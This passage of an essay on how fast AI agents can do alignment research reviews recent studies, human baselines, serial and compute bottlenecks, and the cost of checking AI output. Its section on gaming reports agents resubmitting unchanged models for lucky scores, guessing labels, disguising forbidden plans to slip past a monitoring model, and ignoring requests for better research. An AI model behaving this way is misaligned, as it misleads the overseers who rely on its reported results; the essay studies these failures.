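The August study, by Chen and colleagues, was closer to what an alignment team does before releasing a model. The researchers picked ten well-known failures, such as deception and sycophancy, and had agents look for training methods that would reduce them in small models of two to seven billion parameters.

Four agents first surveyed the published research on a failure. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would:

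1. choose a method and write a short paper about it before seeing any result, so that it could not make up a rationale afterwards;
2. wait for a monitoring agent to approve its code;
3. train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip;
4. send the trained model to a separate program for scoring, post the result for the other agents, and start again.

The agents were not allowed to train the model on answers written by themselves or by any stronger model, because they could then have passed on Claude's good behaviour without discovering anything.

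Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five tests by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect score. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 5% on a third scores about 32%, compared with 55% under an ordinary average. If a method fails to improve on one of the tests, its combined score is zero.

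| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Meets the literal goal in a way the user did not want | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it knows are false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
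| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes secret or harmful steps to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
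| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user | 26% |

On all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The trained models did better on almost every failure when tested with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI invents situations meant to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the response.

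This depended on having several tests to optimize for. When three teams each worked on jailbreaks with only one test, the typical agent closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its own test. But when the researchers tried each team's best method on three other jailbreak tests, the average change was close to zero.

All ten winning methods also made the model worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the alignment failures. The safeguard against such losses reliably detected only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. In the reward hacking run, where the agents closed 96% of the gap, the model also lost ten points in mathematics. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) revised the paper, they dropped "Reliably" from the title, which became *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and wrote that the methods "largely" preserve general ability.

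More searching brought smaller and smaller gains. For two failures, deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues audited methods from the bottom, middle and top of the ranking, using a 10-point scale on which lower scores are better. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, compared with 5.4 with a mid-ranked method and 5.7 with the top-ranked one. On prompt injection, the mid-ranked method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the top-ranked method lowered it to 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited too few methods to tell whether progress stops or only slows down.

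Progress also leveled off in two longer runs. In each, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten failures at once in a larger model. With a 32-billion-parameter model, they reached about four fifths of their final score on the first day. With a 72-billion-parameter model, they found their best method with 80 hours left, and none of the next 112 attempts beat it. If this is typical, running the same search for three months would achieve little more than running it for a week, and a company would need a steady supply of new problems to keep its agents useful throughout a pause.

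A last experiment came closest to what a company would do during its lead, which is to use a model it already has to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap on an audit of ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The winning attempt used about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

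This went much better than April's attempt on Sonnet 4. However, the agents had used the audit as their target, and the result covers only those ten failures. As with Anthropic's blackmail tests, the model may still misbehave in other situations. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements would last through further training on other tasks.

### Whether the comparison with people was fair

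For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The recruits submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures and could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The people and the agents worked under very different conditions. The people wrote proposals, which the study's authors carried out, and never saw the results or got to revise their proposals. The agents saw a score after every attempt and made about 150 attempts per failure. When scores are noisy, the best of 150 attempts will also look somewhat better than it is. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the model and passed the check on its general abilities, but a person who had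 seen their proposal fall short might have fixed it in an afternoon.

One of Anthropic's charts makes the agents' lead over people look larger than it was. On deception, it shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and people 20%, but the 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas. Anthropic writes that Claude's best method, at 82% in the main run, performed 20% better than the best human proposal, which puts that proposal at about 68%.

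The agents and the human researchers also did a similar amount of work. The five agents took 9.7 hours, or about 48 agent-hours, to overtake the best human idea on deception. The six people spent up to eight hours each, or up to 48 hours in total. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, not counting the chips for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. The labour therefore cost about $200 for the agents and up to $7,200 for the people.

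The best human and agent methods for reducing deception both trained the model to answer a question under pressure as it would without the pressure. The agent also added pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything. Since the central idea was the same, much of the agents' advantage on this failure probably came from being able to test and refine it.

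Chen and colleagues accept that this was not a direct comparison, and that researchers at the leading AI companies might have done better with more time and resources. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

A second experiment is better evidence about whether agents need human guidance on such tasks. The agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from one of the human proposals and 30 in which they chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, because they converged on similar methods within about 20 attempts. This seems to conflict with the April study, where varied starting points helped a great deal. One possible reason is that the August agents all began with a thorough survey of the literature, which was mostly the work of people, so a single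 human idea added little to what they had already read.

### How the agents gamed the scores

In both studies, some agents tried to raise their score without solving the problem. On the April mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge to see which ones worked. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Some trained the same model many times and kept the result that happened to score highest.

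Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this cheating. When they closed one loophole, the agents found another. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected and took their main result from the chat task, which was harder to game. Even there, the agents could check their answers against the test as often as they liked, so the 0.97 may be somewhat too high. The best method also worked on mathematics and code, which suggests that much of the gain was real.

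The August agents worked under tighter rules, and a monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents imitated a test's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the winning methods came from cheating. However, the monitor could have missed cheating it did not recognise, and Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

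An agent can also get a misleading score without breaking any rule. In the week-long run on the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring attempt closed 48% of the gap, more than twice as much as the eventual winner. It scored so high partly because the model refused harmless requests, which made it less useful. This attempt would have won if the researchers had not foreseen the problem and added a check that rejected it.

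A team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, found that people can easily miss this kind of behaviour. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, they describe three of their projects, each with four to six Claude agents. To find out what an agent was doing, they copied its conversation partway through and asked the copy about its work.

In the first project, agents worked on teaching a model combinations of concepts. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought all the agents had done useful work. But the transcripts showed that one agent had dropped its own experiment to copy a competitor, another had started optimising directly for the test meant to check its work, and a third had submitted more than ten near-identical attempts in a row to take advantage of random variation.

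In the most successful of the three projects, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive later training. They reached the maximum score almost at once, so the score could no longer measure improvement. They then invented harder tests for themselves and used those to improve their methods. The same thing happened when the team repeated the run. The researchers think that without a score to raise, the agents were free to pursue the purpose of the task, though two runs of one task are weak evidence.

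The third project had no clear measure of success. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers, and a language model graded the post. The agents worked out that the grades were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text, so the post had barely changed after about 150 submissions. When the researchers asked them to do better research, they kept trying to raise the score instead. A repeat with a different Claude model had much the same result. The team acknowledges that asking for a one-sided argument may have encouraged this behaviour.

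### Newer results from autumn 2026

OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI's researchers now write code faster and run more experiments, but the company expects overall progress to speed up by less. The measurements cover AI research in general and do not isolate how much the intern helps with alignment.

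*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that people were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. It also found that agents were not good enough at locating the cheating in a piece of research. Both results matter for alignment because Anthropic expects designing sound tests to become the main bottleneck once agents can supply the methods.

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) tested agents on 152 papers that a leading AI conference had selected for talks, giving the agents background comparable to what the original researchers had. The agents often failed to reach the same key decisions. This counts only partly against them, because a different decision can be just as good. The April agents, for example, did well with methods that experienced researchers had expected to fail.

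*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes between running experiments, working out what to aim for and how to measure it, and making particular AI systems more aligned. Cotton-Barratt thinks today's AI is best suited to running experiments. In the Anthropic studies, the agents ran experiments and made particular models better behaved, but people had already decided what to aim for and how to measure it.

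### What multiplier the studies support

Neither study yields a progress multiplier, because the people never reached the agents' scores and nobody knows how long they would have needed. In April, two people reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days, and the agents added another 0.74 in five. If progress were steady, the agents would have been about 4.5 times as fast:

(0.74 ÷ 5) ÷ (0.23 ÷ 7) ≈ 4.5

But progress is rarely steady. The multiplier was 10 if the two researchers would have needed 50 days to reach 0.97, and 100 if they would have needed 500. They might also never have reached it. The same calculation for August gives a speed-up of at most 1.25, since the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass ideas on which people had spent up to eight hours. That figure is just as uninformative, because the people could not run experiments and the agents kept improving afterwards.

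The April agents also worked 800 hours, about seven times the 112 hours that two people would work in seven eight-hour days. The study's result therefore combines the effects of better research and more hours, and a laboratory could have added some of those hours by hiring people.

Both teams also chose problems that a program can score. Anthropic says it deliberately picked one unusually well suited to automation. Chen and colleagues also had a safety reason, since Bowkis and colleagues warn that errors can go unnoticed when research depends on human judgement. A large speed-up on such problems may do little for alignment research as a whole. Nobody has measured what share of researchers' time these problems take up, but if it were a third and agents solved them instantly, the whole field would go only 1.5 times as fast.

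The measured time also excludes a good deal of work that people did beforehand. In April, they built three datasets, removed patterns that would have let the agents cheat, and wrote the code for the earlier methods. For the August study, people read about 25 examples and 25 model answers for every test they considered. Each failure had three to five tests plus one held back, so they read roughly 2,000 to 3,000 items in total, not counting those for the tests they rejected.

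Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that people need three weeks to prepare a set of tests and another 20 to find a good training method, while agents can find one in a week. The agents search 20 times as fast. With preparation included, however, the work takes four weeks instead of 23, so the multiplier falls to about 5.8. It rises again if the same tests can be used for several problems.

A company could also prepare its tests before it stops capabilities work, so that preparing them doesn't use up any of its lead. But Chen and colleagues note that tests become too easy as models improve, so researchers have to select new ones for each model. The company would therefore probably have to redo some of its preparation once it had the model it meant to study during the pause.

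## Which parts of alignment research cannot be hurried

In Anthropic's studies, agents could try dozens of methods side by side because no attempt had to wait for another. Extra agents help much less with serial work, so a company with only a few months for alignment research needs to know how much of it is serial.

### Soares's argument

In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a toy model in which aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces that nobody can finish sooner. Researchers can work on these four in parallel, so a field with enough people would need 25 years, and having ten times as many would not shorten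 that.

Soares was criticising people who advance capabilities because they expect it to help alignment too. If AGI is 26 years away and their work brings it two years closer, alignment researchers have 24 years for a job that takes 25. The researchers would fail even if that capabilities work also completed all 900 person-years of the research that can easily be split among people.

Soares thinks that many people can study a model's behavior in parallel, since they can all observe the same model at once, but that theoretical work is not easily divided. As he reads the history of mathematics and physics, a field often builds on slightly wrong concepts until a younger generation learns them well enough to see the problem and replace them. If alignment needed three such rounds, he doubts that any number of researchers could complete them in five years. He has also written that alignment researchers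 don't "stack". Four times as many researchers do not finish in a quarter of the time, because each talented newcomer tends to set off in a new direction.

The argument is strongest if capabilities research has less serial work left than alignment research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, had made that comparison years earlier, according to the discussion *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*. One participant cited an interview in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano appears to reject it. A commenter on Soares's note argued that the comparison matters because, if building AGI also requires many steps that must be done in order, only work on those steps brings AGI closer, and other capabilities work does little harm. The commenter guessed that Soares thinks very few of those steps remain.

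Others replied that Soares had taken his examples from mathematics and theory, which may be unusually serial. They argued that engineering work is much easier to divide among many people, as the rapid technical progress of wartime suggests. One response was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem because nobody knows how to do it even in principle, though a huge number of engineers could help once somebody does. Another commenter doubted that people need a complete theory, since rough practical methods might be enough to align AI of about human ability, which could then help align its successors. That is close to Leike's plan, and the Anthropic studies give it some support, since agents made progress on well-known failures by trial and error. The studies do not show whether aligning a superintelligence would require new concepts.

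Soares also measured his 25 years at the speed of human thought, and AI might think faster. To fit 25 years of thinking into a three-month lead, a single line of thought would have to run 100 times faster than a person's. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* thinks about 50 times faster than a person, so it would need six months. At Finnveden's 15 times human speed, the same thinking would take 20 months. Running more copies of the same agent would not shorten these times.

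### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers met a similar problem in the 1960s, when they considered spreading one calculation over many processors. The limit they found bears the name of Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. Suppose a project takes a year. A share *s* of that year goes on things nobody can shorten, and AI makes everything else *k* times faster. The project now takes *s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *k* years, so:

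speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *k*)

If *k* is 30 and a fifth of the time is fixed, the project takes 0.2 + 0.027 years and goes 4.4 times faster. If only a twentieth is fixed, it goes 12.2 times faster.

| Speed of everything else (*k*) | 5% of the time fixed | 20% fixed | 50% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
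| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

With a fifth of the time fixed and the rest of the work done at 30 times the normal speed, a three-month lead yields 13 months of research, compared with 90 if nothing were fixed. Raising *k* from 30 to 100 adds only about one month. Keeping *k* at 30 and halving the fixed share to a tenth adds ten months, so at this point the company should work on removing delays instead of speeding up its agents.

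Leike's limit on the work left to people is a version of the same law, with *k* infinite. But *s* is a share of elapsed time, and the share of labour can be a poor estimate of it. A weekend training run takes two days but very little labour. A laboratory could therefore automate 95% of its researchers' hours and still need far more than 5% of the original time.

The law also assumes that people keep doing the same project in the same way, but Kwa's estimate of productivity at Anthropic suggests that they may not. A commenter on Kwa's analysis considered researchers who spent half their time on work other than coding. If every piece of code needed the same amount of that other work, they could never write more than twice as much code, however fast AI made the coding. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase. Either the other work does not limit research so strictly, or much of the extra code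 adds little.

### Where the time goes

Training is serial because each step adjusts the model the previous step produced. More chips let each step process more examples, up to a point, but the steps still have to run in order. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about four months on 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips if they worked at 40% of their top speed, and about a month on 100,000. Most alignment experiments are much shorter because they only adjust a finished model. In Chen and colleagues' study, the training took about half an hour.

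Researchers can shorten a series of runs by trying several branches at once. Suppose a project needs ten runs in a row, and each result decides between two options for the next. Agents could start eight runs at a time, covering every combination of the next three choices, and finish in four rounds instead of ten. Doing all ten steps in one round would take 1,024 runs, and doing 20 steps would take more than a million. Trammell (2026) gives an extreme example in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, nobody could store all the possible models, let alone test them. He concludes that more computing power lets a laboratory run more series of experiments at once, but shortening any one series takes better technology, such as faster chips.

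Limited computing power also delays experiments. If a cluster can run 20 experiments a week and agents propose 200, the backlog after one week is nine weeks long. Running smaller experiments and using agents that can tell which ones are worth running both help. A pausing company can also move chips from capabilities research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 4% for other research, including safety. Moving the whole 64% would give the other research 17 times as much computing power. By Redwood's formula, that research would go about 3.6 times faster with no extra labour.

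Some research cannot start until there is a capable enough model to study. A commenter on Soares's note gave an example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. People can make little sense of the patterns that small image-recognition networks learn from handwritten digits, but they can understand most of those in larger networks trained on photographs. A company that pauses work on more capable models may face the same problem. It can make some of its existing models misbehave on purpose and study those, or start the pause later, as the *AI 2040* roadmap suggests. Soares expects little time to remain by then, because several groups tend to make the same discovery at about the same time, companies protect their secrets badly, and excited people will persuade themselves that it is fine to go on.

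Human decisions are also hard to speed up. Someone has to choose between research directions, approve a risky experiment or decide that a method has failed. Suppose a task takes 15 working days, followed by a two-day wait for a decision. If agents do the work in half a day and the decision still takes two, the total falls from 17 days to two and a half, which is less than seven times faster. People can save some of this time by agreeing beforehand what they will do after each likely result, or by letting agents pursue two options while they decide. They also have to check the research itself, which may take longer than deciding what to do next. The *AI 2040* roadmap mentions a more radical idea, copying human minds into computers so that people could work at AI speed. One of its authors guesses, with very low confidence, that this would take three to five years of enormous effort with the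 help of powerful AI, which would be too late for a company with a short lead.

Ideas that depend on earlier ideas may be the hardest to hurry. Faster thinking should help if the agents are good enough to have the ideas, but Trammell doubts that adding more agents would help by itself. He writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, the copies would share their biases. He suggests that Einstein and Niels Bohr may have made faster progress in quantum mechanics between them than a hundred Einsteins would have. This is similar to Soares's point about generations, but a company could train some agents differently instead of waiting for new ones to grow up. Trammell thinks AI teams could eventually become more varied than human ones, though they are much less varied today.

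A new copy of an AI agent can start with everything another copy knows, and all the copies can share code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell expects these advantages to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together, followed by a new limit. Nobody knows where that limit is. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to see when the extra agents only repeat work or get in each other's way. A developer could run this test on an alignment problem before its pause, to better judge how many chips to use for running agents.

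### The dispute over computing power

People argue most about the delay caused by waiting for chips. A huge supply of AI labour could speed up research enormously if researchers can make up for a small cluster by thinking harder about each experiment. Otherwise, progress soon reaches a limit that only more chips can raise. Redwood's formula falls between these cases. It has no upper limit, but a thousand times the labour makes research only about 45 times faster on the same machines.

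In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether labour can replace computing power. It could in their basic model, but not in a second model that allows for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. The answer therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones.

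Small experiments often can't fully replace large ones, because some improvements pay off only in large training runs. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each token. In the example, the design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient, but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If much past progress came from ideas like this, a company whose computing power stopped growing would advance more slowly than its record suggests.

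Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks the effect is probably small. He guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and training runs grow little in that time, so the companies' figures would include little of the gain from increasing scale. He wants companies to publish the data that would test this. But his argument is about the pace of progress over months, and it does not rule out that a particular small experiment gives the wrong answer.

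Chips could still limit research during a three-month pause, even though METR, according to Lorica, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this finding because, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic also gave its researchers more chips for experiments. If so, METR may have seen no bottleneck partly because the company kept buying more chips. During a pause, a company would have little time to buy more and would mostly have to redistribute what it had.

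Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the year's Claude models had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Yet he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish also considers compute an important foundation, but expects AI to speed up progress by improving algorithms even if training runs hardly grow. The strongest models may be exceptions to Kaplan's claim about training compute. In a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models probably took more than 10²⁶ operations.

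The research behind a model can be expensive even when the final training run is fairly cheap. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, explain that before the run that produces a named model, the company goes through a long search in which it tests ideas at various sizes, generates data and trains models it never releases. Larsen and Dean rely on this in their proposal to slow AI by limiting the chips available for that search. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on the computing power used for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosive speed-up of AI progress by a year. Such a cap would achieve very little if research did not depend much on computing power.

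### Does alignment need fewer chips?

The *AI 2040* roadmap says safety research probably depends less on computing power than capabilities research does. For example, if alignment research had a labour exponent of 0.7 and capabilities research had Redwood's 0.55, then 20 times the labour with the same computing power would make alignment research 8.1 times faster and capabilities research 5.2 times faster.

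Recent experiments give some support to this. The agents that worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 needed only about 2,400 training examples for their best attempt, whereas testing a better way to train large models eventually requires training a large model. But alignment methods can also behave differently at scale. One of the April agents' methods did well on small models but made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4. If that happens often, alignment researchers will have to run more experiments on the largest models, and their advantage will shrink.

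Alignment research may need fewer chips for its experiments, but the agents also run on chips. Suppose AI supplies all the labour, and the company divides one cluster between running agents and running their experiments. By Redwood's formula, it should give 55% of the cluster to the agents and 45% to the experiments. With a labour exponent of 0.7, the agents should get 70%. In both cases, doubling the number of chips would double progress.

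Theory needs the fewest experiments, so waiting for compute hardly delays it. But Soares expects it to be the most serial part of alignment, so a cluster full of agents might not finish much sooner than a few would. For this work, a company might do better to run fewer copies, each at a higher speed, even if the same chips then produced less total thinking.

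## How long it takes to check AI-produced research

Even with plenty of chips and no waiting for earlier steps, a company would have to check its agents' work before relying on it. Checking a result usually takes a person only a fraction, *v*, of the time a person would have taken to produce it. If a study would take a researcher 40 hours and a colleague can check it in 10, *v* is 0.25.

### The limit that checking sets

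Suppose agents do all the research and the company's staff do nothing but check it. In the 40 hours a researcher used to spend on one study, they can now check four. Faster agents don't change that number, so:

largest possible increase in checked output = 1 ÷ *v*

This is Leike's limit, set by the work left to people, in the case where that work is only checking. If the agents produce 30 studies in the time one person needed for one, and that person can check four in that time, 26 go unchecked. Over a three-month lead, the agents would produce as much research as people would in 90 months, and the staff would check 12 months' worth of it. Checking the rest would take them another 19.5 months.

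| *v* | Limit (1 ÷ *v*) | Studies checked out of 30 | Checked research from a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 30 | 90 months |
| 0.05 | 20 | 20 | 60 months |
| 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 6 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 months |

Only in the top row do the agents hold things up. In all the others, making them faster would just lengthen the queue.

The formula is slightly unfair to AI, because researchers already check one another's work. If each study used to take 40 hours of research and ten of checking, agents save 40 hours out of 50, and the limit is 5 instead of 4. A bigger correction goes the other way. If half the agents' studies turn out to be unusable, a reviewer has to check two to get one good one:

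largest possible increase in usable output = share that pass ÷ *v*

With *v* at 0.25 and half the studies passing, the limit falls to 2.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Leike's hopes for automated research depend on *v* being small. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he argued that in many fields, judging work is easier than producing it. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play, and companies assess their employees in far less time than the employees spend working.

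For research, Leike pointed to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviewers spend about three hours each on it. That makes *v* about 0.012 and the limit more than 80. When separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions, which he considers remarkably high for so little effort.

Two committees that each accept a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them, so an agreement rate of 77% is less impressive than it sounds. At 77% agreement, each committee would reject 46% of the papers the other accepted. In three hours, a reviewer can judge whether a paper looks sound and interesting but can hardly repeat its experiments.

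Leike gave some exceptions himself. An AI could plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it. If people suspect a program is dangerous, they can't simply run it to see what happens. Rewriting it from scratch might then be quicker than finding a hidden flaw. In that case, *v* would be more than 1, and people would save time by not using the agent.

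In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, rejects the general claim that checking a solution is easier than producing one. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops. This is easy, but no method can tell for every program whether it halts. He thinks people believe checking is easier because they have in mind problems whose solutions happen to be easy to check.

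One commenter replied that nobody needs to judge every possible program, because a person can reject one that is too hard to follow and ask the AI for a clearer one. Another commenter thought this would fail against an opponent searching for programs that fool the reviewer. This commenter argued that people find reviewing papers easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty. Someone replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either, and that people can delegate work as long as they have a reasonable chance of catching a cheat.

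In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traced most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano about AI to this question. He wrote that if he thoroughly researched any object in his house, he would usually find that it was worse than it should be in some way he had never thought to look for. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to have the same trouble, because they don't know what to look for either. A commenter had the opposite experience with popular products, usually finding on closer study that they contained clever ideas the commenter would never have thought of. Wentworth thinks delegation has a significant chance of working, though he doesn't expect it to.

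Much of this dispute depends on how sure the reviewer has to be. Someone might need an hour to decide whether a 40-hour study is worth following up (*v* = 0.025), and a full work week to rule out a hidden flaw (*v* = 1). Leike is probably right about the first kind of check, which a company would do most often during a pause. Wentworth's argument applies to the second kind, which the decision to hand over further AI development depends on.

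### Ways to raise the limit

The simplest way to get through more research is to check only some of it. But if three of the 30 studies are wrong and the reviewer picks four at random, there is a 64% chance of missing all three. Random checks are better for estimating how often the agents make mistakes. If a reviewer checks 300 studies and finds nothing wrong, the company can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. At a *v* of 0.25, those checks take as much labour as producing 75 studies. The company still wouldn't know which of the unchecked studies were wrong, so random checking suits research in which a few mistakes do little harm.

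A company can also check only the results it means to use. Chen and colleagues' agents made 1,601 attempts to reduce ten alignment failures, but only ten methods won. Checking only the winners saves a great deal of time, but the winners are also the results most likely to owe their high scores to a mistake or a trick, so reviewers have to check each one more carefully than they would a typical attempt.

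More reviewers raise the limit in proportion. At a *v* of 0.25, seven or eight people could keep up with agents that produce 30 studies in the time one person needs for one. A company that has stopped capabilities work could move its capabilities researchers to reviewing, though they would be slower at first or would miss more. Extra reviewers help less when each study builds on the last. If a step takes a person ten days, agents a third of a day, and checking two and a half days, each step takes almost three days with agents and research goes about 3.5 times faster. More reviewers would shorten a step only if several people could divide up the checking.

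AI reviewers could make a bigger difference. Claude now writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. At half an hour per round, a person would have needed more than three working days. The team also says that nobody keeps a complete picture of the program in their head. That would be a large concession in a safety assessment, though it may be acceptable for a programming tool that developers can fix after release.

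AI reviewers save people time mainly by pointing out flaws. A commenter on Wentworth's first post described a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Even people without much expertise could recognise the tricks quickly once someone pointed them out. If an AI reviewer reduces the human share of the work from 0.25 to 0.05, the limit on the speedup rises from 4 times to 20 times. But people then see only the flaws the AI reports, and a claim that none are left is much harder to check than a reported flaw.

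A company can test its reviewers, human or AI, by planting flaws in research and counting how many they find. In 2022, Leike similarly suggested making some of a model's answers deliberately worse and measuring how long people took to judge them and how often they were right. If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted flaws, they probably miss about a quarter of similar flaws, and they may miss a larger share of the kinds nobody thought to plant.

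### When people read only summaries

With enough agents, people cannot read all the research, let alone check it. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates how far human reading would fall behind. If 10,000 agents each write 1,000 tokens a second, they produce almost a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week get through about 86 million words a day. The agents write roughly 10,000 times as much as the people can read, so someone or something has to condense the research before people can check it.

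Lermen expects the gap to grow to about a million within four years as companies add chips. That growth hardly matters for a pause of a few months, because at the rate he uses, the number of chips would grow by only about a third in three months. A gap of 10,000 is already large enough to make people depend on summaries.

Word counts somewhat exaggerate the problem. Much of what agents write is thinking and failed drafts, which nobody reads in full from a human colleague either. Reviewers mostly need the final method, the evidence for it and a way to look up the details. But what an agent leaves out of its report can matter a great deal. In Arcadia Impact's experiments, the researcher in charge thought all the agents had done useful work until the full transcripts showed otherwise.

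A company can make *v* look as small as it likes by having people check summaries. A person can read a page about a 40-hour study in five minutes, which gives a *v* of about 0.002 and a limit of 480. But that person has checked only the page and has to trust whatever wrote it. Lermen points out that this requires a reliable, aligned AI overseer, which is one of the things alignment research is supposed to produce.

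He also expects reviewers to become complacent. They tend to check less after the first few batches of research turn out to be sound, and frequent false alarms can teach them to ignore warnings. Planted flaws would help here too, because reviewers would regularly have something to find.

### What scientists report

Scientists in other fields already spend a good deal of time checking AI's work. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and several universities surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (2026). The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of that time checking AI outputs, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

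These shares compare checking time with the time saved, while *v* compares it with the time the work would have taken without AI. They still allow a rough calculation of *v*. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) describes the seven hours as a net saving. If a scientist saves seven hours after checking, and the checking takes a quarter as long (an hour and three quarters), the work would have taken at least eight and three quarter hours without AI. So *v* is at most 0.2 and the limit is at least 5. If checking takes a tenth as long as the time saved, *v* is at most 0.09 and the limit is at least 11.

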